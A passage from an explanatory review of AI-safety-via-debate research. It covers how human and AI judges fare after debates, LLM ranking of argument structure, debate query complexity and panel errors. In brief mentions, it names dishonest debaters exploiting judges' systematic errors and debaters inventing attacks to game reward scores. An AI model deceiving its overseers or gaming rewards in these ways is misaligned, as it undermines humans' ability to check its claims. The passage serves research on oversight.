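Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but this difference wasn't significant.

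The AI judges already knew many of the facts:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | yes |

To leave more room for improvement, the researchers also gave the models a general belief about each topic in their instructions. The belief was true in half the cases and false in the rest, and accuracy then started near 50%. Debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, both significant gains, but made little difference to the other three large models. The title's claim that weaker models don't correct their judgments is therefore too strong, though none of the smaller open models improved significantly.

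Even Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely recovered from a false belief. Its accuracy in those cases rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have kept to the assigned perspective because they were instructed to, not because they failed to recognize a good argument.

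The debate format also worked against shared premises, because each debater had to stay consistent with a broad position on the topic. The researchers added this rule because the debaters might otherwise have ended up defending the same position in different words. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, for example, one side could claim that the government limited an existing market for supersonic flight, and the other that it only supported exploratory research because no such aircraft existed. The rule probably made the two sides easier to tell apart, but it also pushed them toward arguing separate cases.

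### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The code and puzzle study had no human judges, so it doesn't conflict with the result for people. Both studies found that debate helps some AI judges and not others. They differ mainly in the gains for AI judges, which were large in three of the five pairs in the code and puzzle study, but smaller and less consistent in the facts study.

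| | Code and puzzles | Little-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sides | the debaters | the researchers |
| What the judge can check | the solution and the critic's objection | little beyond its own knowledge |
| Comparison | a judge who hears only the proposer | the same judge before the debate |
| Score | macro-F1 | accuracy |

The most important difference seems to be what the judge can check. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace the program and see. If a debater says that the government limited an existing market, the judge has to remember whether that's true or guess based on which debater sounds more reliable. Arguing longer doesn't change this unless one side offers evidence that the judge can verify.

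Assigning sides to debaters may also matter. The critic's decision to agree or disagree was useful information in itself. In the facts study, though, one debater always had to defend the false statement, so the fact that they disagreed gave the judge no information. Elasky and colleagues' two-part condition doesn't transfer directly to such debates, because neither debater gives an independent opinion.

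The facts study also had less room for improvement, because most of the large models started above 84%. Its researchers suggest that debate helps most when the judge lacks information, and that it may need a moderate capability gap between debaters and judge. They call the idea about the gap tentative because they didn't vary it. Researchers could separate these explanations by running both formats on the same tasks. For example, a critic free to agree could comment on the statements about technology, and debaters with assigned sides could argue about the programs.

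### Can models follow the structure of an argument?

To rule on the right claim, the judge has to know how the claims fit together. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work this out from a plain list of arguments. They used 19 online debates, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. Annotators had marked which arguments attacked or supported which others, but the models didn't see those links.

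The researchers asked models to rank the arguments by strength, then compared their rankings with those from a formula. The formula starts every argument at 0.5, then raises it for each supporter and lowers it for each attacker, with strong attackers counting for more than weak ones. For the online debates, the rankings from four models given simple instructions had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the formula's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.46 when the researchers gave the models three worked examples and asked them to write out the links between arguments first.

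The models also got better at identifying the links, and their F1 score on the online debates rose from 0.31 without examples to 0.71 with three. They did worse on long debates. With the same worked examples, the ranking correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.33 for the one with 39 and 0.28 for the one with 33.

Reordering the arguments without changing the links between them lowered Llama 3 70B's correlation on the online debates from 0.45 to 0.34, even with the worked examples. A judge that follows the links shouldn't be affected by the order. The models were mostly from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. But the results support asking a judge to list the attacks and supports before ruling.

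Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, used newer models and took the final ranking out of their hands. The judge model only scores how strongly each argument attacks each other one, from 0 to 1. A formula then repeatedly updates every argument's strength:

strength = (1 + 0.6 × total strength of its defenders) / (1 + total strength of its attackers)

An argument defends another by attacking one of its attackers. Each attacker or defender counts in proportion to the judge's scores, and the updates continue until the arguments' strengths stabilize.

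Here is a simplified example from the profit debate, with every attack at full strength:

| Argument | Strength without C | Strength with C |
|---|---|---|
| A. The contract belongs to this year | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| B. The customer hadn't signed off the work by December (attacks A) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C. The customer signed a certificate in December (attacks B) | – | 1.00 |

Adding C more than doubles the strength of A. The numbers would be the same if the profit side had invented the certificate, because nobody has attacked C. GRASP therefore measures structural robustness, meaning how well an argument stands up to the attacks debaters made, rather than truth. Misra and colleagues also found that its scores had little relation to how convincing people thought the arguments were.

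Models agree more on how to rank arguments when they use GRASP. Six models judged arguments on 50 motions. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. When the models ranked the arguments directly, the average tau between two models was 0.34 for arguments that models had written independently and 0.31 for back-and-forth debates. With GRASP, it was about 0.62 in both cases. In one debate about police searches, five models ranked the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th directly, but all six ranked it first or second with GRASP.

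Explaining structural robustness to the models didn't have the same effect. It raised agreement slightly in one setting and lowered it to 0.06 in the other. The improvement came from collecting small judgments and combining them by a fixed rule, which is also how a local ruling works. However, models can agree on a ranking and all be wrong, and a ranking of arguments doesn't answer the main question.

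GRASP also requires the judge to score every ordered pair of arguments, so a debate with 20 arguments takes 380 scores and one with 40 takes 1,560. A structured disagreement should need far fewer, because the judge can ignore everything the debaters agree on. A developer who used GRASP's scores as rewards would have to stop debaters from inventing attacks on every opposing argument.

### How many checks a verdict needs

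In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted how often a judge has to consult human judgment. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every bit the judge reads. It defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge can read, across the question and the transcript, and still reach the right verdict whenever one debater is honest and plays perfectly.

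They represent the question as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An "and" gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an "or" gate gives 1 if at least one is. These match the aggregation rules "all must be true" and "one is enough".

The debaters can follow a single path down through the circuit from the answer. At an "and" gate, the debater who says the result is 0 picks an input they say is 0. At an "or" gate, the debater who says the result is 1 picks an input they say is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge reads. The judge needs one bit for each choice and one for the final check, so a circuit 20 levels deep takes 21 bits.

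This is inefficient when a circuit is deep but has few gates. Alice can instead write out the value of every gate and let Bob point to a mistake, as in doubly-efficient debate. With 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. The general limit is

log₂(number of gates) + 3

The transcript contains over a million entries, but the judge reads 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one.

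The judge can't do much better. Each bit the judge reads can affect which one it reads next, so a judge who reads q bits per debate can reach fewer than 2^q different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach any of them, which takes about 20 readings per debate. Choosing places at random would reduce this by at most three.

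Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of readings the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a million bits, they give around 20, which is the minimum. The total depends on how complicated the judge's own check is. If the check needs as many gates as the square of the question's length, their formula gives about 43.

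The judge uses most of these readings only to find where to look. The equivalent in an ordinary debate would be the note "claim 14", followed by one claim and the two that support it. The judge then makes one substantive judgment, compared with 191 in Li and colleagues' sampling example. This reduction depends on Bob always finding the error, and here he has unlimited computing power to do so.

The proof also requires Alice to write out the judge's check step by step, which she can't do if the judge is a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with debaters of limited ability and whether real language models need so few checks.

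### When the judge gets the point wrong

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* expects a judge's random mistakes to average out over training, but systematic ones remain a problem, as they do for the sampling protocol. For example, people might consistently believe claims that appeal to their emotions. A model that stands in for the human judge can add more systematic errors when it predicts human judgments. Nobody knows how low the total systematic error has to be.

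Adding more judges can help when the judges are people. In the facts study, the researchers combined individual judgments into group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges got more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate didn't help. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

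But adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority verdict would be right about 97% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge's 89.55%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

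Disagreement between judges isn't a sign of useful diversity. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. Without independent answers to check against, the researchers couldn't tell whether the majority was correcting mistakes or making them.

Discussion can make AI judges less accurate. In the facts study, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 49.0% of the time after reading the debate and 44.0% after a discussion that had to end in agreement. When agreement was not required, a copy that was alone in holding the right answer abandoned it in 25.8% of cases, while a copy that was alone in holding a wrong answer switched to the right one in only 17.7%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

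Mixed panels, in which the judges were different models with different personas, did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether the models or the personas made the difference, and it didn't test voting in mixed panels.

In a theoretical paper that the study also discusses, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The experiment gives that idea only limited support, because its debaters argued for assigned statements, whereas a dishonest debater free to choose its claims would look for ones that the whole panel gets wrong.
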